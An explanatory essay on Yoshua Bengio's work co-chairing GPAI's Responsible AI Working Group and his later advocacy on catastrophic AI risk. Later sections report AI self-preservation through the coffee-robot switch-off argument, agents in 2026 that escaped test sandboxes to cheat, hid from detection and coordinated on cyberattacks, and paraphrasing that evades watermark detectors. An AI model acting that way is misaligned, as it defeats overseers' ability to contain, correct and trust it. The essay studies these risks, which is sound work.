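# Yoshua Bengio, the GPAI Responsible AI Working Group and his later AI safety advocacy

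## Bengio as co-chair and what the group meant by responsible AI

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI. From July 2020 until January 2022, he co-chaired an international group of experts on responsible AI. Since 2023 he has warned publicly that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, could cause a catastrophe. The group's reports from 2020 to 2022 show which dangers Bengio and his colleagues were working on before he began giving these warnings, and which they did not address.

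### GPAI and the working group

The group was part of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that fourteen countries and the European Union launched in June 2020. The Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau and the French president Emmanuel Macron had announced the idea in 2018. The news site Science|Business reported at the launch that the two leaders had modelled GPAI on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and that the United States had dropped its opposition only a month earlier. The site also called Bengio the "star recruit" and said organisers hoped his presence would give the new body credibility.

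The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, ran GPAI's secretariat. GPAI's work was based on the AI Principles that the OECD adopted in 2019, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, but the two were separate bodies until 2024.

GPAI had four working groups. Bengio's dealt with responsible AI, and the others with data governance, the future of work, and commercialisation and innovation. At the end of 2020, Bengio's group had 30 members, slightly more than half of them from the social sciences and humanities. The founding governments had designated most of the members, and UNESCO had recommended others. Members from companies building advanced AI included Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, took part as an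 observer.

None of this gave the group power over governments. Each annual report carried a notice that its contents were the experts' personal opinions. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), membership created no legally binding obligations, experts took part as individuals, and a council of member governments approved the projects. GPAI was to focus on applying AI and putting agreed principles into practice rather than writing high-level norms, and it could not work on national defence. This version of the terms dates from after Bengio's time as co-chair, but the notices on the earlier reports are consistent with it.

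The group's reports are therefore limited evidence about Bengio personally. A subject may be missing from the programme because governments wanted applied projects, or because thirty people with different interests could not agree on it.

### Bengio's roles from 2020 to 2023

Canada and France invited Bengio to co-chair the group with Raja Chatila, a specialist in robotics and ethics at Sorbonne University in Paris. Bengio and Chatila wrote in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI’s work on Responsible AI* that they accepted "without hesitation". GPAI introduced them as co-chairs on 7 July 2020, and the group first met on 31 July.

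The co-chairs' job was mostly to convene and steer the group. GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020) logs those first months in fair detail. The group met five times by mid-November. The co-chairs invited members to raise points for discussion and compared progress with the chairs of the other groups. On 8 November they wrote to all members to ask which of five possible committees they would join. They also signed the report's foreword and credited the members with the work. Chatila was on the nine-person committee that supervised the group's first project, but Bengio was not.

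Bengio was still co-chair in November 2021, when he and Chatila signed the foreword to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021). Catherine Régis, a law professor at the University of Montreal, replaced him on 27 January 2022. Mila announced in *Catherine Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable* (2022) that she would chair the group alongside Chatila until 2024, but gave no reason for the change. Mila also mentioned that Bengio was still leading the group's drug discovery project, so he had given up the chair without leaving the group. His public warnings about catastrophic risk began more than a year later, so the timing doesn't suggest that they were why he stepped down.

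In October 2022, *AI for Public Good Drug Discovery* (Cohen and Layne, 2022) listed Bengio as an expert of the working group, and a month later GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) listed him as an ordinary member. His status had changed again by July 2023, when *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) named him as a co-author but marked him as an "invited specialist", which set him apart from the group's own experts. Foundation models are AI models that learn from large amounts of data, and developers can then adapt them to many tasks.

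### The 2020 mandate

The mandate in the 2020 GPAI report describes the AI the group wanted as human-centred, fair, equitable, inclusive, respectful of human rights and democracy, and beneficial to the public. The group's task was to promote the responsible development, use and governance of such systems "in congruence with the UN Sustainable Development Goals", which are the targets on health, education, climate and other matters that UN members set for 2030. "Responsible" therefore meant contributing to goals such as public health and climate action as well as avoiding harm.

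The mandate also implies that harm from AI comes from the people who develop and use it. In their foreword, Bengio and Chatila wrote that AI could damage people and communities if developed and used in "careless or devious ways". In this view, AI is a powerful instrument, and the question is who builds it, for whom, and under what rules. The mandate does not separately address systems that cause harm by pursuing goals nobody gave them.

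The group's first project was a survey of existing responsible AI initiatives. It chose The Future Society, a non-profit, from nine bidders to do the work. The Future Society identified 30 promising initiatives and made nine recommendations. The co-chairs took up three themes: focused committees on pressing problems, a committee on governance, and better inclusion of people such initiatives tend to leave out.

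Five committees followed. Four of them each took a Sustainable Development Goal:

- drug discovery and open science (health)
- climate change (climate action)
- AI and education (quality education)
- governance and transparency of social media (peace, justice and strong institutions)

The fifth, on governance, applied to all the others. The co-chairs said they sought areas where markets and existing government policies were not enough to reach the UN goals. They were looking for neglected benefits at least as much as neglected dangers.

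Safety was one of several criteria against which the fifth committee might certify and audit AI systems. The others were accountability, transparency, fairness, respect for human rights and the promotion of equity. Bengio and Chatila had given nearly the same list in their introduction to the group, with robustness added. The group did not say what would make a system unsafe. The 2020 report also quotes the OECD's principle of "robustness, security and safety" without elaborating. Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 report mentions people losing control over AI.

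After talks with GPAI's steering committee and council, the group chose climate and social media as its priorities for 2021. It also pursued drug discovery jointly with a subgroup on pandemics. The governance committee, the only one whose brief included safety, got no project of its own that year.

### Climate and social media in 2021

Chatila co-led the climate project with Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society. Two outside organisations, Climate Change AI and the Centre for AI and Climate, worked with the group on a roadmap for governments. Much of it covered useful applications, such as forecasting solar power or spotting deforestation in satellite images, and how to move them from research into use. It also covered the ways AI can raise emissions. People can apply it directly to polluting activities, it can increase demand for goods and services that pollute, and the computers it runs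 on use energy and materials. To address these, the roadmap proposed taking climate effects into account in AI regulation, public funding and procurement.

The social media project was closer to the problems that later occupied Bengio. Alistair Knott, Dino Pedreschi and Kate Hannah led it, and Bengio was a committee member. It studied recommender systems, the AI systems that choose what each user of a platform sees. The 2021 GPAI report describes the worry as a feedback loop. A recommender learns what a user likes from their clicks, which depend in turn on what it has already shown them. Over many rounds, this loop can in theory push a user towards almost any part of the internet, including extremist material.

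It was unclear whether this happens in practice. Some studies had found sizeable harmful effects, while others had found small ones or none. According to the project, the findings differed because nearly all the researchers had worked from outside the platforms and could not test cause and effect. Such a test involves showing different versions of the recommender to different groups of users and comparing how the groups then behave. Companies already run these experiments, mainly to measure user engagement. The project proposed that governments work with companies to run the same experiments and also measure how users relate to harmful content.

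The proposal was deliberately modest. Governments would learn about a system's effects without seeing its code or anyone's personal data. The first trial would concern terrorist and violent extremist content, on which governments and companies were already cooperating. Deciding what else should count as harmful was harder. The project proposed leaving this to each country's communities, with the greatest say for the people who suffer most from harmful content, and tried this approach in New Zealand. By November 2022 the US and New Zealand governments had announced a pilot with Twitter and Microsoft, using privacy software from OpenMined.

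In AI safety, a system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. A recommender that leads people to extremist videos because such videos hold their attention would be an example. The working group treated such recommenders as a problem of transparency and democratic oversight. It asked how governments could find out what the systems were doing, and assumed that the companies could change them if they wished.

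### Drug discovery, the project Bengio led

The drug-discovery project is the best evidence of how Bengio himself applied the idea of responsible AI. He led the project with Alice Oh, a computer scientist at KAIST in South Korea. Allison Cohen, who worked at Mila, and Elliot Layne, a doctoral student at McGill University, wrote up the results in *Artificial Intelligence for Public Good Drug Discovery* (2021), after monthly expert meetings between May and September of that year. The pandemic subgroup formally issued the report.

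They start from a market failure in antibiotics. Bacteria evolve resistance to existing drugs, so doctors reserve a new antibiotic for patients whom the older ones no longer help. This is medically sensible, but it means the new drug sells in small quantities. Developing a drug takes about 10 to 12 years and costs on the order of $2.6 billion, and revenue from the drugs that succeed has to cover the many that fail. (Cohen and Layne elsewhere give a range of $1 billion to $3 billion for trials and regulatory review alone, so the figure is rough.) Most pharmaceutical companies have therefore essentially stopped looking for new antibiotics.

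Their stopping costs society far more than the profit they forgo. Drawing on a British review of antibiotic resistance, Cohen and Layne reported that deaths from resistant infections could rise more than tenfold, to 10 million a year by 2050, and that the accumulated cost could reach about $100 trillion. Both projections assume that nothing changes, so they are better read as a measure of the stakes than as a forecast. Resistant infections were already killing 35,000 people a year in the United States. Drugs for tropical diseases that mainly affect poor countries also lack paying customers.

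AI's role in the argument is to make the search cheaper. A model can learn from known molecules which features make a drug toxic or effective, then screen or design new candidates before anyone tests them in a laboratory. Researchers had already found one new antibiotic, halicin, this way. But such models need a great deal of data, including data on failures, because they cannot learn what makes a bad drug from good drugs alone. Companies keep most of this data secret. A patent protects a finished drug but not the experimental results that led to it, and nobody has much reason to publish a failed experiment. In Science|Business' *AI-assisted drug discovery held back by private sector secrecy on datasets* (2021), Bengio called the shortage of open data "a failure of the principle of profit maximization by individual actors". A company that released its data would lose ground to competitors,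 even though the field would move faster.

The report recommends that governments fund research where the market will not, pay for clinical trials of promising drugs, and require recipients to share their data and keep prices low in poorer countries. Cohen and Layne considered several ways to compensate companies for sharing data, including a new legal right to royalties whenever somebody else profits from it and a government payment once the data had proved valuable. They also wanted an international non-profit organisation to coordinate the effort.

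This applied the 2020 mandate, using AI to serve a UN goal and governments to correct the market. The report may also help explain why control over AI was not a concern. Cohen and Layne wrote that the machine learning of the day was incapable of many things people associate with human intelligence, including "deep conceptual understanding and creativity". They used the phrase "a potentially existential risk" about infectious disease, not AI.

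Most of the report's section on risk concerns privacy, consent, fair access and bias, but its last item, on page 24 of 25, covers dangerous biological molecules. Cohen and Layne warned that synthesising genetic sequences is getting cheaper and easier, which increases the danger of spreading information about the make-up of "infectious microbes and deadly viruses". They singled out gain-of-function research, in which scientists study the mutations that would give a virus a harmful new ability. They wrote that the committee's call for open science does not cover such results, and that anyone thinking of publishing biological knowledge should first consider what malicious people could do with it.

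This single paragraph leaves open who should decide what is too dangerous to publish, and by what test. The danger it describes comes from synthetic biology, and it does not discuss the possibility that a model trained to avoid toxic molecules could also help someone look for them. Still, a deliberately released virus could kill enough people to count as a catastrophic risk by any definition, and a committee under Bengio was willing to restrict openness, its central recommendation, because of that risk. The working group's framing could include catastrophe caused by a person with bad intentions, which fits the "devious" half of the 2020 foreword, but catastrophe caused by an AI system itself would have needed a different framing.

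### What came of the project and the group

Bengio supervised a follow-up in October 2022. By then his team had taken the recommendations to governments, companies, health agencies and investors. Cohen and Layne reported that the G7 countries counted drug resistance among their top priorities. But companies found that existing open data appeared too slowly or was too poor to use, and venture capital funds wanted returns sooner than drug development allows. The team also found that non-profit organisations were already working on neglected diseases, often without much expertise in AI. It therefore proposed a "moonshot" that would supply them with AI specialists and shared data, starting in Canada and then seeking support from other countries.

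There is little sign that the proposed international non-profit partnership got much further. CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that supported the working group, describes it in *Artificial intelligence for drug discovery* as still to be created and invites interested organisations to get in touch. The archive in the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI* has no report on drug discovery later than October 2022.

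The working group grew quickly, to 64 experts by November 2022, partly because it had absorbed the pandemic subgroup that February. In July 2024 the OECD (2024) announced that it and GPAI would form a single partnership, initially of 44 countries, and pool their experts. The partnership kept the GPAI name and now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, and more than 500 experts.

The last roster, in GPAI's *Working Group on Responsible AI*, lists Amir Banifatemi and Francesca Rossi as co-chairs and omits Bengio. It also lists six projects, including ones on social media, the environment, gender equality in AI and the transparency of algorithms in government. The group's final reports came out in November 2024, with a notice that the member countries had not approved them.

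## Why Bengio turned to catastrophic risk in 2023

Bengio knew the main argument for catastrophic risk before he became co-chair. In the autumn of 2019 he discussed it publicly with Stuart Russell, who later observed the working group, and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with him. In 2023 he mainly changed his estimate of how soon the danger could arrive.

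### The 2019 exchange

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not come with a drive to dominate. Russell disagreed in a Facebook thread, transcribed in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

Russell's example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1 and the chance that the person intervenes is *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses, however small *p* is. It needs no hatred or survival instinct. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, one a system adopts because it helps with another goal.

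LeCun answered that nobody competent would build such a robot. Designers would include safeguards in its objective and add more as problems came up. In the coffee example, a penalty larger than *p* for pressing the button would protect the person. If that failed, people could physically attack the machine or build a second one solely to stop it. Russell doubted that designers could get the objective right in advance. He pointed to Facebook, which had rewarded its systems for clicks and later had to stop. LeCun took the same episode as evidence that companies correct their mistakes.

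Bengio pressed LeCun to answer Russell, then summarised both sides and took a position between them. He wrote that it was unclear whether people could handle misalignment, but "reasonable to think we will be able to in the future". He thought machines that could defeat human safeguards were possible, though probably not soon, and that it was not too early to study the problem. He also worried that someone might release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed for power, and that the AI would not have to be superintelligent (far better than humans at nearly everything) to do great harm.

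Francesca Rossi, who later co-chaired the working group, was more optimistic than Russell. She expected that combining machine learning and symbolic reasoning would help align machines with human values, though she agreed that this was still a research challenge.

Bengio later judged himself more severely in an October 2026 letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He wrote that he had "minimized the arguments of some of my colleagues" until ChatGPT appeared. He could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time.

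The 2019 comments support the second part of this, since Bengio did think the danger was distant and probably solvable. But he defended Russell's argument against some of LeCun's replies, and seems instead to have minimised its bearing on his own work. In August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that he had read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and understood the argument intellectually, but carried on with his research, "somehow looking the other way".

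He also wrote there that in those years it had never occurred to him that some knowledge could be dangerous. This is hard to reconcile with the drug discovery project he led in 2021, whose report advised against publishing some research on viruses.

### ChatGPT and the pause letter

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he recalled, he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its errors. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he thought such models lacked. He suspected the improvement came from more computing power and training rather than any new principle. He had also spent over two years working on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap in reasoning.

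Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but he revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. The new estimate was his expert judgement rather than the output of a model, but it removed his main reason for leaving catastrophic risk to others.

Bengio's first public step was to sign an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates his signature to 29 March 2023. The letter called on AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. As worded in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), it called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and for governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly.

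Bengio's reasons for signing were still close to the working group's concerns. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* (2023), he wrote that the likely danger came from "humans with bad intentions or simply unaware of the consequences". He named disinformation and the concentration of power, and again called for public funding for AI in health and climate. He also mentioned that AI systems could turn out harmful despite their programmers' intentions, but described this as a longer-term risk that was harder to predict. He added that he would probably not have signed a year earlier.

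Loss of control became central to Bengio's concerns within two months. On 22 May he published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, on how an autonomous AI could harm a large fraction of humanity. At the end of May he and Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow winner of the 2018 Turing Award, were the lead signatories of a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the newsletter Obsolete recounts. On 24 June he answered 22 objections in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*.

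### Loss of control, misuse and concentrated power

The FAQ contains a rough formula for the risk. Bengio asked readers to estimate the probability of four statements, assuming that governments make no relevant changes:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
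- **C:** if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then about P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]. If A has a probability of 50%, B and C 20% each, and D 90%, the risk is 1.8%. If defences are 50% likely to hold, it rises to 9%. The formula is approximate because it treats B and C as independent, and it is mainly useful for finding which step people disagree about.

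B is misuse and C is loss of control. They need different remedies, because an AI that perfectly obeys its owner does not protect people from an owner who wants to kill them. Concentration of power is a further danger, because a company or government could use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else without intending mass death. Bengio also counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic.

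In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he described two problems that both need solving: the technical problem of making a very capable AI behave as intended, and the political problem of stopping people from abusing it or building it recklessly. Measures against one danger can make another worse. For example, publishing a model's code spreads power more widely, but also gives it to anyone who wants to misuse it.

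### AI that exceeds human ability

Bengio's argument that people could lose control of AI starts from the idea that brains are biological machines, so nothing in principle stops people from building a machine that learns as well as they do. Such a machine would have an advantage over brains because it could copy itself onto many computers and pool what each copy learned faster than people can by speech, which carries only about 39 bits a second.

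Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" and that he considers it harmful when such talk dominates public discussion. LeCun argued in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually in many fields rather than in a sudden leap, and that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, according to Park (2026), in *Yann LeCun: AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction*.

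LeCun's exception is a large one because much of AI research is mathematics and software. Bengio had argued in 2024 that AI would only have to match the best human AI researchers to become dangerous. A company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of such a system, and they might improve AI within months. An AI might also be dangerous if it beat people only at persuasion or hacking.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society. AI may speed up the search for drugs, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). All three also doubt that AI can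 yet do open-ended research by itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected papers that AI agents had written.

The point about institutions is strong where AI's effects depend on a hospital or an employer choosing to adopt it. Bengio's drug discovery project had met the same obstacle, since making the search for drugs cheaper did not fund the trials. The point is weaker for attacks, because a criminal or a runaway agent needs no one's approval. Slow institutions also take longer to defend themselves, and Bengio gives this as a reason to start early in his 2024 post, since laws and treaties can take decades. Kapoor and his co-authors do not deny the danger. They want society's ability to withstand harm to become central to managing it, and they criticise those who rely mainly on slowing AI down.

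### Unintended goals and self-preservation

Bengio argues that a very capable AI is dangerous only if it pursues the wrong goals. He expects it will, because people cannwrite down everything they want, so they give the system a measurable stand-in and it optimises that. His favourite comparison is with corporations, which society tells to make a profit within the law but which look for loopholes or lobby to change the law.

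In 2024, Bengio described the problem more precisely. Suppose an AI has a main goal *G* and must also respect a safety rule *S*, written in ordinary language. If *G* is easy to reach under every reading of *S*, nothing goes wrong. If it is hard, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it tends to find readings of *S* that fit the wording but not the intent. The better the AI is at searching, the more of these readings it finds. Staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings also help an AI reach almost any *G*, as with the coffee robot.

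LeCun replied in 2019 that machines should be easier to correct than people or companies, since engineers can change a machine's objectives directly. He also thought instrumental goals were much weaker than built-in ones, and observed that orangutans are intelligent but do not seek to dominate. Bengio conceded at the time that people have more control over a machine's objective than over a person's. He has since stressed that engineers design only how a system learns. They understand little of what it has learned, so they may not know what needs correcting, and they may not get many attempts to correct it.

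Bengio also argued that someone might deliberately give an AI the goal of surviving, a simpler answer that does not depend on instrumental goals. He agreed with LeCun that AI could help defend against AI, but LeCun's guardian machine would itself have to be reliably safe, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. An attacker may also have the advantage, just as a new virus can spread while the defenders are still looking for a treatment.

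### The incidents of 2026

In 2019 LeCun could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and compare arguing about rogue machines to arguing about the sex of angels. AI agents now act on real computer networks, and some have behaved in ways their developers did not want. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio described agents that broke out of their test environments to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had given them, including cyberattacks.

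He traced this to training. Models first learn to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, completed tasks and responses that human raters like, which makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. A model that deceives a rater can earn the same reward as one that does good work. If he is right, the problem will get worse as models get better at finding such shortcuts, unless training changes.

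LeCun remains unworried about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He attributes the incidents to leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain agents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. Such leaks may well explain how the agents got out, but not why they used the opening to cheat and hide, which Bengio's account addresses.

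The incidents are good evidence for Bengio's claims that agents pursue goals nobody intended and that containment can fail. They are weaker evidence of self-preservation, since an agent that escapes to cheat on a task may have no goal beyond the task. Bengio wrote only that a survival goal may explain some behaviour, such as how models react when they learn that a new version will replace them, and he called his explanations hypotheses.

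### Competition and caution

In 2019 LeCun asked why anyone would be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. Bengio's answer is competition. In the spring of 2023 he wrote that less cautious companies had an advantage after ChatGPT, and that he suspected many people inside these companies wanted regulation to level the playing field. In the May post he also described a process like natural selection, in which companies, armies and hobbyists try many designs and copy the ones that work best. If systems with more autonomy perform better, they will spread, even if nobody set out to build a dangerous one.

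Bengio argued in 2024 that companies can't always be relied on to make safe products, even though customers and courts punish those that don't. His examples were thalidomide, a drug that caused terrible side effects, and fossil fuels. In such cases, a company can profit while others bear most of the harm. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme case, since it would harm everyone and the courts that could award damages might no longer exist.

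LeCun said in Seoul that AI development would be safer than building jet aircraft, given suitable safety standards. He conceded a good deal by adding that condition. Aircraft are safe partly because regulators enforce standards on every manufacturer, and Bengio has named the US aviation regulator as a possible model. LeCun and Bengio disagree about how hard the standards would be to meet and whether development should slow until companies can meet them.

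### Acting on an uncertain risk

None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. Bengio argues that even a modest probability justifies acting now, because the loss could be enormous and irreversible. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. By that reasoning, any far-fetched danger could justify any sacrifice.

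Bengio answered that neither the probability nor the loss has to be extreme to justify precaution. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5%, and a regulator would not ignore a 5% chance of a far smaller disaster. But these estimates are intuitions about something that has never happened, and Bengio accepts that policy cannot rest on them alone. Precaution could also do harm by delaying medical advances or, at worst, by leading to a surveillance state in the name of safety. Bengio opposes such a state partly because nobody would be able to correct authoritarian rulers' mistakes with AI.

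His position on this had also changed. In his post on the pause letter, he had distanced himself from "long-termism", the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. He wrote that more distant risks are more uncertain, while harm to people alive today is more tangible. By June he was answering almost the same argument from an imagined critic. He distinguished unlikely events from uncertain ones, and argued that people should investigate a plausible danger rather than dismiss it because its details are unclear. His shorter timeline also meant the danger could affect people already alive.

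Some people asked Bengio to stop talking about extinction because they thought it drew attention away from discrimination and other harms AI already causes. He replied that people don't ignore future sea levels just because climate change is already causing droughts, and that audits, oversight and legal duties would help with both kinds of harm. His reply is persuasive about these measures but less so about attention, which is limited. Bengio cited statements by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak in 2023 as evidence that the alarm was helping. The statements showed that leaders were talking about regulation, but not that victims of present harms would benefit from it.

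### How this differs from responsible AI

The working group wanted AI that respected human rights and served the UN's goals, and Bengio kept that aim. His argument about catastrophe differs from the group's work in four ways.

| | The working group, 2020–2022 | Bengio's argument from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Particular people and communities, such as social media users or patients without effective drugs | Potentially everyone, including people who never use AI |
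| How | Careless or malicious people, biased systems and neglect by markets | Loss of control over AI, deliberate mass harm, or abuse of concentrated power |
| What counts as evidence | Measured effects of systems already in use | Arguments about how AI learns, trends in ability, expert estimates and early incidents |
| Who must prove what | Governments and researchers must find out whether a system does harm | Developers must show that a highly capable system is safe before people get access to it |

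The last two rows are connected. The social media project could propose comparing groups of users because a harmful recommender can be changed after the results come in. Nobody can run that experiment on an AI that might permanently escape human control. If proof of harm would arrive too late, someone has to prove safety beforehand, and Bengio assigns that task to the developers. The group's governance committee had considered a certification that would also have placed a burden of proof on developers, though the group had not said what would count as safe.

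## The 2023 proposal to require detection tools before release

In July 2023, Bengio and fifteen other researchers proposed that developers be required to show that people could recognise a powerful new model's output before releasing it. The proposal appeared in a report from the working group's social media project. Bengio had signed the pause letter four months earlier, so the proposal may link his work on responsible AI to his warnings about catastrophe.

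### The rule

Knott and colleagues wanted the rule to apply to any organisation that develops a new, state-of-the-art foundation model. Before releasing the model, the organisation would have to demonstrate a mechanism that can tell the model's output from other content "with a high degree of reliability". On release, it would also have to give the public a free tool that uses this mechanism, so that anyone could submit a text or image and learn whether the model had generated all or part of it.

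Under the proposal, a developer without a working detector could not release its model to the public. The authors wanted governments to make this a legal requirement because they did not expect every company to comply voluntarily. They called it a minimal condition and suggested others that might follow, such as documenting a model's biases. Developers could choose their own detection method but would have to show that it worked against current evasion techniques.

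### How detection works and how people evade it

The first method is a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can later recognise. In a design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), which the report cites, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to select a set of favoured words from the vocabulary, then makes the model slightly more likely to pick one of them. Anyone with the key can recreate these sets and count the favoured words in a text. If half the vocabulary is favoured at each step, a 200-word text written by a person should contain about 100 favoured words. It would contain 140 or more by chance less than once in 100 million texts, so a text with 140 almost certainly carries the watermark.

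Paraphrasing replaces the words that carry the pattern. If it lowers the count to 120, chance alone would produce such a text about once in 350 tries, which is too often to justify accusing a student of cheating.

A statistical classifier instead looks for patterns that nobody deliberately added to the text. Some classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Others make small changes to a passage and use a language model to calculate the probability of each version. AI text tends to score higher than its altered copies because the model that generated it picked likely words. Editing removes this signal by replacing those words with less likely ones. Classifiers also become less accurate as models write more like people.

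In the third method, the developer keeps a private log of everything its model generates, and the detector searches the log as a plagiarism checker would. This resists paraphrasing better, since a search can match meaning as well as wording, but someone can still evade it by rewriting a text heavily or splicing it with others. The log also won't include anything the model generates on somebody else's computer. At a US Senate hearing that July, Stuart Russell, another of the report's authors, described an encrypted log that would let a platform check a text without exposing private information. He credited GPAI with the proposal, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

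Provenance tracking attaches a record of origin to content and updates the record as people edit and share the content. For example, a camera could record when and where it took a photograph. The record can be lost when someone copies the words into a new document or takes a screenshot, and a missing record proves little unless most genuine content has one. The 2023 proposal suggested that paraphrasing products might have to pass the record on.

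### The GPT-2 precedent

The proposal's main precedent was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI worried that people would use it to flood the internet with fake text, so in 2019 it released a small version in February, a larger one in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it worked with outside partners to study how well people and software could spot the model's writing.

People did badly, especially when researchers showed them only the most convincing samples. Classifiers did better. Their accuracy was about 95% on texts of around 200 words, but it fell as low as 74% when someone had adapted the full model to a specialised subject.

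Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, and a detector that is equally accurate on human and AI essays. At 95% accuracy, it catches 95 of the AI essays but also flags 45 of the 900 human ones, so only 68% of its flags are right. At 74% accuracy, it catches 74 and wrongly flags 234, so only 24% of its flags are right. These percentages also depend on how common AI writing is. If AI had written half the essays, 95% of the flags would be right at 95% accuracy.

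These figures describe a model that is now seven years old, so they are of little use for judging how well today's models can be detected. GPT-2's release is more useful as a precedent for the procedure, though an imperfect one. OpenAI never said that the release depended on a working detector, and it doubted that automatic detection would remain feasible. Knott and colleagues inferred that the detector had helped justify the release. They also observed that OpenAI did not repeat this documented, staged process for GPT-3 or GPT-4.

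### The case for the rule

Knott and colleagues gave practical reasons for the rule. Teachers need to know what their students wrote themselves, social media companies need to find disinformation campaigns, and police need to counter impersonation and phishing. Shoppers may want to know whether product advice comes from a person. They also argued more generally that people rely on knowing when another person is addressing them, so a reader who mistakes a machine's text for a person's is "fundamentally misled". They concluded that people have a right to know.

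The proposal placed the duty on developers partly because labels are easy to lose. Even if a chatbot identifies itself as AI, a user can copy its answer and post it under their own name. Laws can require users to disclose this, but readers still need a way to identify AI text when users don't. In October 2023, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues added a technical reason in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*. They saw a growing consensus that detection would stay reliable only if the generator supported it, which only its developer can arrange.

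Developers have some reason to provide detection tools even without a requirement, because models can deteriorate when they train on AI output. But according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), providers often want to let customers create content without any sign that AI made it. A follow-up article, *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024), cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had kept a detector internal for two years. The detector was reportedly 99.9% effective on ChatGPT text of sufficient length. In a survey, however, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it supported detection and a rival did not.

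If that accuracy held for human writing too, about 99% of the flags in the essay example would be right. The episode therefore supports both claims behind the proposal, that a developer can build a good detector and that competition can stop it from releasing one. A rule that binds all developers would remove the competitive disadvantage of releasing a detector. It would be less effective against people who evade detection or use models whose developers ignore the law.

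### Open questions and the October version

The July report ended with a long list of questions, including how accurate a detector must be and what it should report when a person has edited AI text or an AI has edited a person's text. Others were whether the rule should cover small companies and universities, and who would enforce it against open models, which anyone can download and modify.

The October article addressed some of these. It had twelve authors, again including Bengio, and changed the rule's scope from state-of-the-art models to models "intended for public use". A company could therefore use a model internally without offering a detector, but even a less advanced model would need one if it was meant for the public. This was a sensible change for a rule about deception, since a small model can also produce convincing text. Businesses that build products on someone else's model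 would have no separate duty to provide a detector.

The 2023 proposal suggested that the tool handle long texts of mixed authorship by marking the suspicious passages and giving a probability for each. It should classify a document with a few scattered AI suggestions as human-written and one full of them as AI-generated. For very short texts, it might give no answer. Marking passages is more informative than a single verdict, but the proposal doesn't define how many AI suggestions make a document AI-generated.

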